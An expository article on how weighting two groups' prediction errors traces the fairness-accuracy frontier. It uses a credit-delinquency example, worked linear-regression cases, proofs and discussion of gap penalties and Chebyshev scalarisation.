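# Weighting group risks to trace the fairness-accuracy frontier, and the meaning and choice of the weight

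## What is traded off when one predictor serves two groups?

Banks, hospitals and employers use statistical models to predict whether a borrower will repay, whether a patient has a disease, or whether an applicant will do well in a job. Usually one model serves everybody, and it predicts better for some groups than for others. Sometimes a change that makes it more accurate for one group makes it less accurate for another. The designer who sets the model's objective, whether an engineer, a firm or a public authority, then has to decide how much each group's errors count. A standard way is to multiply each group's average error by a weight and pick the model with the smallest total. Changing the weights can change which model is picked and how its errors are divided between the groups.

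### Loss, group risk and the risk gap

Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Access in the United States*, linked the credit records of more than 25 million people to census and tax data. Among people aged 35 to 42 with a middling credit score of 650, 61% of Black borrowers and 47% of White borrowers became delinquent (at least 90 days late on a payment) within four years. A lender who sees only the score has to make the same prediction for all of them.

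A predictor is a rule that turns inputs (here the score) into a prediction (here a probability of delinquency). A loss measures how far off a single prediction was. Squared loss is the square of the difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the borrower fell delinquent and 0 if not. A prediction of 54% has a loss of about 0.21 if the borrower falls delinquent and 0.29 if not.

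The group risk is the average loss over the members of one group. For a predictor f, inputs X, outcome Y and group G, it is

R_g(f) = E[ loss(f(X), Y) | G = g ].

Papers often call the groups red and blue, so let R_r be the risk for Black borrowers and R_b the risk for White borrowers. "Risk" here means prediction error, not a borrower's risk of default. The risk gap, |R_r − R_b|, measures unfairness. A different choice of loss captures some other measures of fairness.

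If a group's true delinquency rate is q and the lender predicts p for everyone, the group's risk under squared loss works out at q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The part q(1 − q) is noise, which no prediction from the score alone can remove. The part (p − q)² is the penalty for missing the group's own rate. Putting in the two rates for a score of 650 gives this:

| Prediction for everyone | Red group's risk | Blue group's risk | Risk gap |
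|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.2820 | 0.2540 | 0.0280 |
| 47% | 0.2575 | 0.2491 | 0.0084 |
| 50% | 0.2500 | 0.2500 | 0 |
| 54% | 0.2428 | 0.2540 | 0.0112 |
| 61% | 0.2379 | 0.2687 | 0.0308 |
| 70% | 0.2460 | 0.3020 | 0.0560 |

A prediction of 61% is best for the red group and 47% is best for the blue group. Anywhere between the two, a step that lowers one group's risk raises the other's. (A full model makes a prediction at every score, and each group's risk then averages over all its members, but the conflict has the same source.)

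A large accuracy gap between groups does not by itself show such a conflict. In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) studied a widely used credit score in a panel of 50 million US consumers and found that it predicted later default 7% to 9% less well for minority or low-income mortgage applicants. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a score ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter. They also trained their own models on 219 items from the credit reports of about 365,000 applicants. Neither fitting a separate model to each group nor reweighting the data to give both groups equal influence changed the gap much. About half of the gap came from the credit files, since disadvantaged applicants more often had few accounts, a past default or no mortgage on record.

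The two groups' interests conflict only when the relationship between inputs and outcomes differs between them. If the inputs are simply noisier for one group, the same predictor can be best for both, and reweighting will not change the gap in risk that remains. *Algorithm Design* (Liang, Lu and Mu, 2023) distinguishes these two cases.

Credit seems to have some of both. The AUC depends only on ranking, so adding 14 points to the predicted risk of every Black applicant would not change the AUC within that group. A shared model can therefore rank people well inside each group and still underestimate one group's risk, the kind of error Bakker and colleagues found at a score of 650. They note that a later version of Blattner and Nelson's study found no such error among mortgage applicants, so the size of the conflict probably depends on the borrowers studied.

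### Why not use two models?

If a lender could predict 61% for red borrowers and 47% for blue borrowers, their risks would be 0.2379 and 0.2491, the lowest in each column of the table. No single prediction achieves both. If the model can use group membership and take any form, each group can have its own best predictor and the conflict disappears. A gap of 0.0112 remains because blue borrowers' outcomes are noisier.

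The law often restricts the use of separate models for separate groups. Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025), in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, point out that the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits lending decisions based on attributes such as race or sex, and that the Act is usually read as also prohibiting separate models. In hiring, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act discourages them.

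Even where no law applies, the designer may not know who belongs to which group when the model is in use. Credit files do not record race, so Blattner and Nelson had to infer it from names and addresses. Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro (2020), in *Minimax Pareto Fairness*, favour a single classifier for this reason. The designer needs group labels in the training data to calculate the group risks, but the trained model runs on the ordinary inputs alone.

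Martinez and colleagues also argue against separate classifiers on practical grounds. Splitting the data leaves little data for training a small group's classifier, as earlier researchers had warned. A shared model can apply patterns learned from the larger group to the smaller one where the two are alike.

The distinction between one model and two is less sharp than the legal rule suggests, because a flexible model can treat the groups differently without receiving the group label if its other inputs predict membership. Liang and colleagues cite work in which purchase data predicted gender almost perfectly. Such inputs reduce the conflict, which is greatest when the inputs predict group membership poorly and relate to outcomes very differently in the two groups.

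### Dominance and the two frontiers

Each available predictor can be plotted as a point, with the red group's risk on the horizontal axis and the blue group's risk on the vertical axis. Points further left are better for the red group, and points further down are better for the blue group. The two risks are equal on the diagonal.

One predictor dominates another if its risk is no higher for either group and lower for at least one. In the table, predicting 47% dominates predicting 40% because both groups' risks are lower. Likewise, predicting 61% dominates predicting 70%. Concern for either group's accuracy gives a designer no reason to choose a dominated predictor.

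A predictor is Pareto-optimal if no available alternative dominates it. The term comes from economics, where an allocation is Pareto-optimal if nobody can gain without somebody else losing. In the lending example, the Pareto-optimal predictions are those from 47% to 61%. Their pairs of group risks form the Pareto frontier. On the chart, this is the lower-left edge of the cloud of points, from the blue group's best point to the red group's best point.

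The fairness-accuracy frontier also takes into account the gap between the two groups' risks. Liang and colleagues say that one predictor FA-dominates another if the red group's risk, the blue group's risk and the gap between them are all at least as low, and at least one is strictly lower. The frontier consists of the pairs of risks that no available predictor FA-dominates. Since FA-dominance requires the gap to be no larger, as well as both risks to be no higher, it is harder to achieve than Pareto dominance. Every point on the Pareto frontier is therefore also on the fairness-accuracy frontier, but some points on the fairness-accuracy frontier may not be on the Pareto frontier.

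### Two trade-offs under one name

People who speak of a trade-off between fairness and accuracy may mean either that greater accuracy for one group reduces accuracy for the other, or that greater overall accuracy reduces equality between the groups.

Suppose the two groups of borrowers are equally large. The prediction with the lowest average error is then 54%, with an average risk of 0.2484 and a gap of 0.0112. Moving the prediction to 50% closes the gap but slightly reduces overall accuracy, raising the average risk to 0.2500. It lowers the risk for the blue group (White borrowers) from 0.2540 to 0.2500 and raises it for the red group (Black borrowers) from 0.2428 to 0.2500. The move therefore transfers accuracy from Black borrowers to White borrowers, which the average and the gap alone don't show.

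(The equal-risk point also shows how little equality of risk can amount to. Under squared loss a prediction of 50% scores exactly 0.25 whatever the borrower goes on to do, so a lender who says "fifty-fifty" about everybody achieves a risk gap of zero between any two groups on earth.)

Equalizing a predictor's accuracy across two groups sometimes makes it worse for one group without making it better for the other. Liang and colleagues imagine a hospital whose algorithm correctly diagnoses 90% of Blue patients and 50% of Red patients. Suppose the available tests allow no more than 50% accuracy for Red patients. The hospital can then close the gap only by misdiagnosing more Blue patients, which philosophers call levelling down. The levelled-down predictor is not Pareto-optimal, because the original is better for Blue patients and no worse for Red patients. But it is still on the fairness-accuracy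 frontier, because no available predictor with a gap of zero is more accurate for either group.

Such cases arise only when the inputs are group-skewed, meaning that one group has the lower risk even under the model that is best for the other. The lending example is group-balanced, meaning that each group has the lower risk under its own best prediction, so the two frontiers coincide and the only tradeoff is between the two groups' accuracy.

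### The weighted objective

To pick a point on the Pareto frontier, the designer can choose a trade-off weight λ between 0 and 1 and look for the predictor that makes

λR_r + (1 − λ)R_b

as small as possible. In words: multiply the red group's average error by λ and the blue group's average error by what is left of 1, add the two, and take the model with the lowest sum. At λ = 1 only the red group's errors count, and at λ = 0 only the blue group's. For borrowers with a score of 650 the answer is a prediction of λ × 61% + (1 − λ) × 47%, so that λ = 0.5 gives 54% and λ = 0.9 gives 59.6%. As λ rises from 0 to 1 the prediction runs through the whole Pareto frontier, and it does so in many richer models too, given conditions on the shape of the set of achievable risks.

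The sum contains no term for the risk gap, and Fallah and colleagues stress that λ does not directly control fairness. In the example, the gap is 0.0084 at λ = 0, vanishes near λ = 0.21, and then widens to 0.0308 at λ = 1. A designer who raises the weight on the red group to be fairer will therefore make the risks less equal over most of that range.

Researchers in multi-objective optimisation, the branch of mathematics that deals with several goals at once, used weighted sums of this sort long before the debate about algorithms. The sums help them find solutions that cannot improve on one goal without getting worse on another. The result that Martinez and colleagues rely on dates from 1968. Their contribution was to make each group's risk a separate objective. They observed that earlier work on fairness had mostly weighed error against unfairness and had not weighed the groups' risks against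 each other. They tried the approach on tasks that included predicting deaths in intensive care and classifying skin lesions, and they recommended the point on the frontier where the worse-off group's risk is smallest.

Economists treated the question as a trade-off between equity and efficiency. Liang, Lu and Mu defined the fairness-accuracy frontier to include the best choices of designers with very different values, from those who minimise total error to those who care first about equality. The *Journal of Political Economy* published the finished article, *Algorithm Design* by Liang, Lu and colleagues (2026), with Kyohei Okumura as a fourth author. The article assumes that the designer knows exactly how inputs and outcomes are distributed in each group. Fallah and colleagues (August 2025, revised October 2026) dropped that assumption and studied what happens when the designer has only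 a limited sample. They also interpreted λ as a welfare weight, as in public economics, that gives the relative social cost of errors in the two groups.

That reading makes it hard to treat λ as a technical setting. If one group has nine times as many members as the other, a lender who sets λ = 0.5 weights the groups equally but gives each member of the smaller group nine times the weight of each member of the larger one. The lender may think of this setting as neutral, but it is not obvious which kind of equality the lender should want, or whether the lender should be the one to decide. The law may also bear on these questions. Some difficulties are mathematical or statistical and arise before this choice, such as whether every point on the frontier corresponds to some weight, and whether a model trained on a few thousand borrowers will land near the point its designer chose. If real frontiers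 are short, with the two groups' best models close together, much of the argument about λ will be over very small differences in error.

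## How does minimising a weighted sum of group risks trace out the frontier?

Under very mild conditions, every model on the curve traced by λ is Pareto-optimal. Whether the curve includes every Pareto-optimal model depends on the shape of the set of risks the available models can achieve.

### An example with one coefficient

Suppose a lender predicts how late a payment will be by multiplying one input X by a coefficient β. The best coefficient is 1 for the red group and 2 for the blue group. The average of X² is 1 in the red group and 4 in the blue group, so a typical blue input is about twice as large. In both groups the outcomes scatter around the best prediction with a variance of 1. Under squared loss the group risks are

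R_r = (β − 1)² + 1

R_b = 4(β − 2)² + 1.

The 1 at the end of each line is noise. The 4 comes from the larger blue inputs, because the model multiplies any error in β by X and squared loss then squares the product.

Setting the derivative of λR_r + (1 − λ)R_b to zero gives 2λ(β − 1) + 8(1 − λ)(β − 2) = 0, so the minimiser is β = (8 − 7λ)/(4 − 3λ).

| λ | β | Red group's risk | Blue group's risk | λ/(1 − λ) |
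|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 1.80 | 1.64 | 1.16 | 1 |
| 2/3 | 1.67 | 1.44 | 1.44 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.50 | 1.25 | 2.00 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 1.31 | 1.09 | 2.92 | 9 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 | no limit |

Every coefficient from 1 to 2 minimises the weighted sum for some λ. For any coefficient outside that range, some coefficient inside it gives at least one group a lower risk and neither group a higher one. For instance, β = 2.2 gives the blue group the same risk as β = 1.8, but it gives the red group a risk of 2.44 instead of 1.64.

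Equal weights give 1.8 rather than the midpoint, 1.5. At 1.5, a small step towards 2 lowers the blue group's risk four times as fast as it raises the red group's. A designer who counts the two risks equally therefore keeps moving towards 2 until the two rates match, at 1.8. The designer would have to set λ = 0.8 to reach the midpoint. Fallah and colleagues make the general point that equal concern for two groups does not mean equal weight on their ideal coefficients.

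### Why every minimiser is Pareto-optimal

Let f be a model that minimises λR_r + (1 − λ)R_b for some λ strictly between 0 and 1. Suppose another available model, f′, dominated f, so that R_r(f′) ≤ R_r(f) and R_b(f′) ≤ R_b(f), with at least one inequality strict. Since λ and 1 − λ are both positive, multiplying the first inequality by λ and the second by 1 − λ, then adding them, shows that f′ has a strictly smaller weighted sum than f. But f minimises that sum, so no available model dominates it.

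This argument assumes nothing about the models or the loss, so it holds for decision trees, neural networks or a shortlist of ten models that a vendor sells. It does require f to be the true minimiser, so it does not apply to a neural network whose training stopped at a decent but suboptimal solution.

A similar argument shows that the models move along the frontier in one direction. Let f be the minimiser at λ and f′ the minimiser at a higher weight λ′, still below 1. Each has the lower sum under its own weight. Adding those two inequalities and simplifying gives

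R_r(f′) − R_r(f) ≤ R_b(f′) − R_b(f).

If the red group's risk had gone up, the blue group's would have gone up at least as much, and f would dominate f′, which the proof above rules out. So raising λ never raises the red group's risk and never lowers the blue group's.

The proof breaks down at the endpoints. At λ = 1, for example, the blue group's multiplier is zero, so a model that is better only for the blue group has the same weighted sum. Suppose the lender adds an input that is zero for every red borrower, such as the balance on a type of account that only blue borrowers hold. Its coefficient has no effect on R_r, so at λ = 1 every value of the coefficient gives the same weighted sum, including values that produce absurd predictions for the blue group. Such models are only weakly Pareto-optimal. *Scalable Min-Max Optimization via Primal-Dual Exact Pareto Optimization* (2025) defines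 this to mean that no alternative lowers all the objectives at once.

*Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (Liu and Molinari, 2024) solves this problem by breaking ties in favour of the other group. Fallah and colleagues avoid ties by assuming that each group's inputs vary enough to determine a single best set of coefficients. The one-coefficient example meets that assumption, so ties do not affect its endpoints.

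### Why every Pareto-optimal point has a weight

For the converse, we start from a Pareto-optimal model with risks (x*, y*) and look for a λ at which no other model has a smaller weighted sum. Let A be the set of all pairs of risks that some model achieves, together with every pair that is worse than one of these for one or both groups and better for neither. Suppose A is convex, meaning that it contains the line segment between any two of its points. Let Q be the set of pairs whose first risk is strictly below x* and whose second is strictly below y*.

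1. A and Q have no point in common. A shared point would mean that some model had lower risks than (x*, y*) for both groups.
2. A straight line can separate any two convex sets in the plane that have no point in common. So there are numbers a, b and c, with a and b not both zero, such that ax + by is at least c everywhere in A and at most c everywhere in Q.
3. Neither a nor b is negative. A extends without limit to the right and upwards, so a negative a or b would eventually push ax + by below c.
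4. The point (x*, y*) belongs to A and is also the corner of Q, so ax* + by* equals c exactly.
5. Divide everything by a + b and let λ = a/(a + b). Every achievable pair (x, y) then satisfies λx + (1 − λ)y ≥ λx* + (1 − λ)y*, so the model that started the argument minimises the weighted sum at this λ.

Mathematicians call such a line a supporting line. Martinez and colleagues state the result for any number of groups and take it from a 1968 paper by Arthur Geoffrion. They say the weights are strictly positive, but this fails at the ends of the frontier. In the example, β = 1 is Pareto-optimal because any other coefficient is worse for the red group, but it is selected only by λ = 1, which gives the other group zero weight. Geoffrion's theorem covered "properly" efficient points, which exclude cases where one group's loss per unit of another's further gain grows without limit.

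Weights of 0 and 1 are necessary only at the ends of the frontier. If step 5 produces λ = 1, x* is the lowest red risk that any model achieves, so the point is the red group's end.

Randomising between models is one way to make A convex. If a lender uses one model for a random 30% of applicants and another for the rest, each group's risk is the 30/70 weighted average of its risks under the two models. By varying that share, the lender can reach any point on the segment between the two models' points. Liu and Molinari build this into their definition of an algorithm, which gives a probability for each decision instead of a fixed decision.

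Averaging the predictions of two models works at least as well when the loss is convex, as squared loss and most standard losses are. For each person, and so for each group, the loss of the average prediction is then no greater than the average of the two losses. This requires the averaged model to be available, which Martinez and colleagues argue is a reasonable assumption for neural networks because large networks can approximate almost any function.

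They say that logistic regression, which passes a weighted sum of inputs through an S-shaped curve, does not meet their condition because the average of two such curves is not another such curve. Fallah and colleagues avoid this problem by averaging the coefficients instead of the predictions. The usual loss for logistic regression is convex in the coefficients, so the theorem covers it.

The same reasoning covers the one-coefficient example. Its achievable pairs form a curve, which is not a convex set, but adding all the worse pairs fills in the region above the curve, and the resulting set is convex. Fallah and colleagues prove that with two or more inputs, the achievable pairs of a linear regression form a convex set even without adding the worse pairs. If A is not convex, some Pareto-optimal models may not minimise the weighted sum for any weight.

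When the groups are balanced, the two frontiers coincide. Fallah and colleagues prove this by comparing every other achievable pair of risks with a point on the curve. In the example, the curve crosses the line of equal risks at 1.44. If both risks in a pair are 1.44 or more, the equal-risk model is at least as good for both groups and has no gap. If the red risk is below 1.44, as in (1.25, 2.50), the curve has a point with the same red risk and a lower blue risk, here (1.25, 2.00), which also narrows the gap. The same argument works with the groups swapped.

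A linear regression is balanced unless one group's outcomes are much noisier than the other's. In the example, it is unbalanced only if the blue group's noise variance exceeds the red group's by more than 1, or the red group's exceeds the blue group's by more than 4.

### The sliding line and the exchange rate

There is also a way to see all this on the chart, with the red group's risk on the horizontal axis. For a fixed λ, all pairs with the same weighted sum c lie on the straight line

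λR_r + (1 − λ)R_b = c,

which has a slope of −λ/(1 − λ). When c is small, the line lies below and to the left of everything achievable. Raising c slides the line up and to the right, parallel to itself, until it first touches the achievable set. The point of contact is the minimiser.

At λ = 2/3 the line has a slope of −2 and touches the frontier where both risks are 1.44. The frontier is smooth there, so it has the same slope as the line. Lowering the red group's risk by 0.01 therefore raises the blue group's by about 0.02. The ratio λ/(1 − λ) is the rate at which blue risk rises as red risk falls at the point of contact.

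The weighted sum is smallest at that point because a unit of red risk counts for two units of blue risk in the objective. Nearer to the blue group's best model, cutting red risk by one unit costs less than two units of blue risk, so it pays to move on. Past the point of contact it costs more than two. (Whether a designer who sets λ = 2/3 must also believe that red errors are twice as bad is a moral question, and the geometry doesn't settle it.)

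The rate applies only to small moves. Going all the way from the equal-risk point to the red group's best model lowers the red group's risk by 0.44 and raises the blue group's by 3.56, an average rate of about eight to one.

Some frontiers have corners or straight stretches. At a corner, lines with many slopes touch the same point, so a range of weights selects the same model. Along a straight stretch, a line of matching slope touches every point, so the weight does not determine which one the designer gets. Liu and Molinari exclude straight stretches by assuming that the inputs vary smoothly. For inputs that take discrete values, they suggest adding a little random noise, which can leave the achievable set almost unchanged.

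### Two related results

The theorem closely resembles Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, from 1940s statistics. Wald considered decision rules whose risk depends on an unknown state of the world. He called a rule admissible if no other rule does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. Under certain conditions, every admissible rule minimises the average risk for some set of probabilities over the states, or is a limit of rules that do. The argument for two groups is the same, with groups in place of states and weights in place of probabilities. The interpretation is different because a probability describes what the statistician believes about a single unknown state, while both groups of borrowers exist and λ is chosen.

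The weighted sum is also related to the support function, which measures how far a set extends in each direction and completely describes a convex set. Choosing λ amounts to choosing a direction that points down and to the left, and the smallest achievable weighted sum gives how far the set extends in that direction, up to sign and scale. Fallah and colleagues show that their weights and Liu and Molinari's directions describe the same frontier.

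An existing model is not on the frontier if its weighted risk is above the minimum at every λ from 0 to 1. In the example, a model with group risks of 1.5 and 1.6 has a weighted risk of 1.53 at λ = 2/3, where the minimum is 1.44, and its weighted risk is above the minimum at every other λ too. Liu and Molinari use the support function to build statistical tests of whether a better alternative to an existing algorithm exists.

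A designer may also want to measure accuracy and fairness with different losses, for instance by counting wrong diagnoses for accuracy and comparing treatment rates for fairness. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) extend the method to that case in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*. The achievable set then has three dimensions, one for each group's accuracy loss and one for the difference in fairness losses. The sliding line becomes a plane, and λ alone no longer determines its orientation.

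### Formulas for the best model

The solution to the one-coefficient example extends to linear regression with any number of inputs. Let β_g be the best list of coefficients for group g, and let Σ_g be the matrix of average products of the inputs in that group, E[XXᵀ | G = g]. In the example Σ_r was 1 and Σ_b was 4. A group's risk is its noise plus (β − β_g)ᵀΣ_g(β − β_g). Setting the derivative of the weighted sum to zero gives

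λΣ_r(β − β_r) + (1 − λ)Σ_b(β − β_b) = 0,

and solving for β gives

β_λ = (λΣ_r + (1 − λ)Σ_b)⁻¹(λΣ_rβ_r + (1 − λ)Σ_bβ_b).

This is an average of the two groups' ideal coefficients, but each group's influence depends on Σ_g as well as on its weight. A group has the most influence on the coefficients of inputs that take large values in that group, because errors in those coefficients raise its risk most. If Σ_r and Σ_b are equal, β_λ reduces to the plain average λβ_r + (1 − λ)β_b. Otherwise, with several inputs, β_λ may not lie on the straight line between β_r and β_b.

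For probabilities, Martinez and colleagues give a formula that places no limit on the form of the model. Let p_g(x) be the density of group g at inputs x, meaning how common those inputs are in the group, and let q_g(x) be the probability of the outcome for its members with those inputs. The best prediction is

h_λ(x) = [λp_r(x)q_r(x) + (1 − λ)p_b(x)q_b(x)] / [λp_r(x) + (1 − λ)p_b(x)].

This is because the weighted sum is the average loss in a hypothetical population where red people make up a share λ. The formula gives the true probability of the outcome among members of that population with inputs x. Predicting the true probability minimises the average loss for both the Brier score, which is squared loss applied to probabilities, and cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened.

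At a credit score of 650, where the groups' delinquency rates were 61% and 47%, λ = 0.5 gave a prediction of 54%. In a model that covers all scores, the prediction also depends on how common a score of 650 is in each group. If that score were twice as common among red borrowers, the prediction at λ = 0.5 would be (2 × 61% + 47%)/3, or about 56%.

The formula also shows that λ makes no difference at inputs where q_r(x) and q_b(x) are equal, or at inputs that only one group has.

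### Retraining over a grid of weights

In practice the designer has a sample with n_r red and n_b blue examples, and minimises

(λ/n_r) × (sum of red losses) + ((1 − λ)/n_b) × (sum of blue losses).

Each red example gets a weight of λ/n_r and each blue example a weight of (1 − λ)/n_b. Most training software accepts weights for individual examples, so this takes no new algorithm. Ordinary training weights all examples equally, which implicitly sets λ to the red group's share of the sample. With 2,000 red and 8,000 blue examples, λ is 0.2.

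The designer holds out part of the data, trains a model on the rest for each λ in a grid, and calculates each group's unweighted average loss on the held-out data. Plotting these pairs of losses gives an estimate of the frontier. The held-out data matter because a model's loss is usually lower on the examples it was trained on, and this difference may be larger for the smaller group. The plotted points will still contain some estimation error, and a few may be dominated.

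An evenly spaced grid of weights can leave large gaps between points on the frontier. In the one-coefficient example, raising λ from 0 to 0.5 increases the blue group's risk only from 1.00 to 1.16, while raising λ from 0.9 to 1 increases it from 2.92 to 5.00. Even with 50 evenly spaced weights, the number Fallah and colleagues used in their simulations, the last step would increase it from 4.41 to 5.00. Adding weights wherever neighbouring points are far apart is better.

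Linear regression doesn't require repeated training. The designer calculates once, for each group, the average products of the inputs with each other and with the outcome, then solves a small set of equations for each λ. For other models, one could also avoid retraining by estimating the densities and probabilities in the formula for h_λ and recombining them at each weight. Martinez and colleagues warn that this splits the data between groups, so a small group's estimates gain nothing from the larger group's examples. When they predicted deaths in intensive care, accuracy for the worst-off group was 70.7% with this method and 72.6% with a single model trained on the weighted loss, though a difference that small could be chance.

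A designer who wants only the point where the two groups' risks are equal can skip most of the grid. Since R_r never rises with λ and R_b never falls, the designer can try a weight, see which group has the higher risk, and halve the remaining range each time.

A full grid of weights soon becomes impractical as the number of groups grows. The intensive-care study had eight groups, and a grid in steps of 0.1 would have required 19,448 combinations of weights. Martinez and colleagues instead searched for the model with the lowest risk for its worst-off group. Their algorithm trains a model, shifts weight towards the groups whose risk is at or above the lowest worst-group risk found so far, and trains again. It converged in their experiments, but they had no proof that it always does.

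## Which points on the frontier can no weight reach?

Training a model at every weight λ from 0 to 1 can still miss part of the fairness-accuracy frontier. If the inputs are group-skewed, the frontier includes a section where both groups' risks rise while the gap between them narrows, and no weight produces the models in that section. Weighting can also miss some Pareto-optimal models if the set of achievable risks is not convex.

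### Group balance and group skew

Inputs are red-skewed if the red group has the lower risk even under the blue group's best model, and blue-skewed in the reverse case. With balanced inputs, the fairness-accuracy frontier is the Pareto frontier. Liang and colleagues prove that with red-skewed inputs, the fairness-accuracy frontier starts at the red group's best point, follows the Pareto frontier to the blue group's best point, and then continues to the point with the smallest gap between the two risks. Both risks rise along that last stretch.

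It follows, as Liang and colleagues put it in the published article, that concern for fairness can justify lower accuracy for both groups if and only if the inputs are skewed. For example, some clinicians recommend taking race out of prediction formulas even though they accept that it helps to predict outcomes in every group. If the inputs are skewed, a strong enough dislike of gaps could explain that recommendation. If they are balanced, no dislike of gaps could, however strong. (Whether anyone should want to level down is a question for theories of justice.)

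Skew can arise when the data are noisier for one group. Suppose outcomes depend on the inputs in the same way in both groups, but hospitals keep less accurate records for poorer patients. The same model is then best for both groups, but poorer patients still have the higher risk under it. If instead the noise is equal and the groups differ only in how outcomes depend on the inputs, the inputs are balanced under squared loss.

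Real data may combine the two. For linear regression, Fallah and colleagues' condition for balance compares the two effects. The inputs are red-skewed when the blue group's extra noise exceeds the red group's loss from using the blue group's best coefficients.

### A noisier blue group

In the earlier one-coefficient example, both groups had a noise variance of 1. Raising the blue group's to 3 gives

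R_r = (β − 1)² + 1

R_b = 4(β − 2)² + 3.

The blue group's extra noise is 2, above the limit of 1 for balance, so the inputs are now red-skewed. The gap is

R_b − R_r = 3β² − 14β + 17,

which is positive for every β and smallest at β = 7/3. Between β = 2 and β = 7/3, the red group's risk rises from 2 to 2.78 and the blue group's from 3 to 3.44, while the gap falls from 1 to 0.67. The gap falls because the blue group's risk is at its minimum at β = 2, so the first steps away from there cost that group almost nothing. The red group is already well away from its own best coefficient, and its risk climbs quickly. At 7/3 the two risks are rising equally fast, and beyond it the gap widens again.

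No λ from 0 to 1 gives a β above 2. The noise does not affect which coefficient minimises the weighted sum, so the minimiser still falls from 2 at λ = 0 to 1 at λ = 1. Even a designer who ignores the red group's errors will stop at 2, because a larger β would not reduce the blue group's errors. On the chart, the part of the frontier that no weight reaches slopes upwards, whereas a line of equal weighted risk slopes downwards for any λ strictly between 0 and 1.

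### Adding a penalty on the gap

Liang and colleagues recover the whole frontier by adding a third term to the objective. The designer minimises

γ_r R_r + γ_b R_b + γ_f |R_r − R_b|,

where γ_r and γ_b are positive weights on the two risks and γ_f is a penalty on the gap, which may be zero. They prove that the solutions to this problem, over all such weights, make up exactly the fairness-accuracy frontier.

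When the red group has the lower risk, the objective rearranges to

(γ_r − γ_f)R_r + (γ_b + γ_f)R_b.

If γ_f is larger than γ_r, the red group's net weight is negative. The objective then improves when predictions for red people get worse, so long as the blue group's risk stays the same and remains the higher of the two. With γ_r = γ_b = 0.5, the noisier-blue example gives these results:

| γ_f | Red group's net weight | β | Red group's risk | Blue group's risk | Risk gap |
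|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1.80 | 1.64 | 3.16 | 1.52 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | −0.5 | 2.09 | 2.19 | 3.03 | 0.84 |
| 2.5 | −2 | 2.20 | 2.44 | 3.16 | 0.72 |
| no limit | no limit | 2.33 | 2.78 | 3.44 | 0.67 |

Raising the penalty from 0 to 2.5 cuts the gap by more than half. The blue group's risk is 3.16 in both cases, so the whole reduction comes from worse predictions for the red group.

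With balanced inputs the penalty is harmless in this respect, because it only has the same effect as changing λ. In the original example, where both noise variances are 1, equal weights give β = 1.8, with risks of 1.64 for the red group and 1.16 for the blue group. The red group has the higher risk, so the penalty adds to its weight. At γ_f = 1/6 its net weight reaches 2/3 and both risks equal 1.44. A larger penalty changes nothing, because any further shift in the red group's favor would give the blue group the higher risk, and the penalty would then add to the blue group's weight instead.

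The penalty has its most abrupt effect when the model can use group membership. Every λ strictly between 0 and 1 then gives each group its own best prediction. For borrowers with a credit score of 650, this left a gap of 0.0112, which the lender could close only by deliberately mispredicting for Black borrowers, for instance by predicting 72% instead of 61%. The best choice is to leave the gap unchanged if γ_f is below the weight on Black borrowers' risk, and to close it completely if γ_f is above that weight.

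Liang and colleagues find the same turning point for a regulator who controls the inputs of a company that cares only about accuracy. Under certain conditions, a regulator with a low γ_f should let the company see everything, including group membership. One with a high γ_f should add noise to the better-off group's data.

### Why λ does not measure fairness

Raising λ never raises the red group's risk or lowers the blue group's, so the difference R_r − R_b never increases. How the risk gap |R_r − R_b| changes depends on the difference's starting value.

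With balanced inputs, the difference starts positive and becomes negative as λ rises, so the gap shrinks and then grows, as it did for the borrowers with a score of 650. With red-skewed inputs, the difference is negative from the start, and raising λ steadily widens the gap, from 1 to 6 in the noisier-blue example. With blue-skewed inputs, raising λ steadily narrows it. The weights alone are therefore not enough to tell whether a model trained at λ = 0.8 is fairer than one trained at λ = 0.5.

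The notation adds to the confusion. Wei and Niethammer (2021), in *The fairness-accuracy Pareto front*, observe that many popular fairness methods minimise

error + λ × unfairness,

where λ multiplies a measure of unfairness and not a group's risk. Raising that λ never makes the best model less fair by the chosen measure, so it does work as a dial for fairness. A reader who moves between papers has to check which λ is meant.

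### Models that a weighted sum passes over

Wei and Niethammer's main concern is with shapes that are not convex. Suppose a lender has to buy one of three models, with these pairs of risks for the red and blue groups:

- Model A: (1, 5)
- Model B: (5, 1)
- Model C: (3.2, 3.2)

Model C is Pareto-optimal, since it is better than B for the red group and better than A for the blue group. It is also the only model with no gap. But its weighted risk is 3.2 at every λ, while A's is 5 − 4λ and B's is 1 + 4λ. C's weighted risk is no higher than A's only when λ is at most 0.45, and no higher than B's only when λ is at least 0.55, so no weight selects C. The lender who tries every weight will see only A and B, and may conclude that a large gap is unavoidable.

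One response is to randomise. If the lender uses A for a random half of applicants and B for the rest, the risks are (3, 3), which is better than C for both groups. In general, lotteries over models make the set of achievable risks convex, so a model that no weight selects must be worse than some lottery over the others.

But two identical applicants can get different answers because of a coin toss. The lender also has to toss the coin separately for each applicant, because a single toss for everybody would leave one whole group with a risk of 5. Averaging the two models' predictions instead doesn't help when the lender can only approve or refuse.

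Randomising can also waste accuracy. Some fairness methods take a trained classifier and flip a random share of its decisions until the groups' error rates match. In *Rethinking Pareto Frontier*, Chai, Lu and Wang (2026) compare this with methods that can also move the score cut-off for a positive decision. They assume that each group's ROC curve, which plots true positives against false positives as the cut-off moves, is concave. Moving the cut-offs can then raise the share of actual negatives classified correctly by the same amount in both groups, which improves accuracy without changing the gap in error rates. Chai and colleagues point out that other methods can therefore achieve results beyond a frontier drawn with random flips alone.

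### Chebyshev scalarisation

Wei and Niethammer recommend replacing the sum with a maximum, a method known as Chebyshev scalarisation. Applied to two group risks, it starts from the lowest risk that any model achieves for each group, R_r* and R_b*, and then minimises

max{ λ(R_r − R_r*), (1 − λ)(R_b − R_b*) }.

Across the lender's three models, the lowest risk for each group is 1. At λ = 0.5, A and B each score 2 and C scores 1.1, so the method selects C, as it does for any λ from about 0.36 to 0.64.

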